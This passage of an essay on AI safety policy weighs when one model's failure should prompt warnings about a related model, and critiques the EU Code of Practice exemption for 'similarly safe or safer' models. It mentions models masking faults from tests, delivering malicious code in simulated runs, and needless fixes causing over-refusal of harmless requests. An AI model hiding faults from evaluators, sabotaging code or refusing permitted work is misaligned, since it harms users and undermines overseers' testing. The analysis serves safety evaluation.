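If failing to warn about a real fault would do nine times as much harm as a needless warning, the developer should warn users whenever the probability that B has the mechanism is at least 10%. In the worked example without masking, that probability was still 33% after one negative test, so the warning should stay. A second, independent negative test would lower it to 6%, and the developer could then withdraw the warning.

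Drug regulators reason in a similar way. According to *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology*, a reasonable suspicion of harm can be enough for a committee to reject a drug, but approval requires established evidence that the drug works in humans. The paper also describes an exception from the 2014 Ebola outbreak, when the World Health Organization recommended some unregistered treatments based on animal studies alone because leaving patients untreated was certain to be catastrophic.

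The case for warning readily therefore depends on false alarms doing little harm, which isn't always true. If a developer warns about ten relatives that each have a 20% chance of sharing a fault, about eight of the warnings will be false. Users may then ignore later warnings, which reduces L for those warnings. A needless repair can also do damage, for instance by making a model refuse harmless requests. Withdrawing a model does far more harm than warning about it, particularly if people switch to something worse. If a needless withdrawal does as much harm as the failure it was meant to prevent, the threshold for withdrawal rises to 50%.

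If one version fails, shared lineage can justify precautions for the other before it is tested, provided they take little effort and are easy to reverse. Examples are a notice to users, closer monitoring and an earlier place in the queue for testing. Shared lineage is rarely enough to justify withdrawing the untested version, unless the possible harm is severe and the two versions are very closely related.

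Clearing a model through tests takes a lot of evidence, even without masking. Opus 5.5 delivered no malicious code in 300 simulated runs. If those runs were independent, a true rate above 1% would be unlikely. But a 1% rate would still mean 1,000 attacks in 100,000 similar tasks, and the runs were not fully independent because the researchers used each exercise three times.

### The EU rule on "similarly safe or safer" models

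European rules already allow one model's record to count in favor of another. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show they comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to providers of models that pose systemic risk, meaning the most advanced models on the European market.

Under the July 2025 code, the developer of a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" does not have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that the developer may also skip the independent external evaluation that the code otherwise requires. To skip it, the developer must show that the model is similarly safe to one that already complies with the code, partly by showing comparable benchmark performance.

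Similar benchmark scores are a reasonable basis for an exemption when the danger depends mainly on what a model can do. If one model can't usefully help someone build a weapon, another that scores no higher on good tests of the relevant skills probably can't either, even if the two work by different mechanisms.

Similar scores are a much weaker basis for the presumption when the danger depends on what a model tends to do. Experiments by Lu and colleagues and by Chang and colleagues showed that models with similar scores can still differ in how they respond to further training and in which jailbreaks work on them. If a developer could also rely on not knowing of any relevant difference between the models, the rule would come close to what Steel calls simple induction, and the developer who had looked least closely would qualify most easily.

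The exemption from external evaluation carries more risk than the exemption from publishing a summary, because skipping an evaluation prevents some information from being produced, rather than just keeping it from the public. Elsewhere, the chapter expects developers to use state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one allows them to rule out systemic risk "conclusively". By that standard, a developer seeking to skip an external evaluation should have to list what changed since the reference model and show test results for the stages those changes could affect, including tests for masking.
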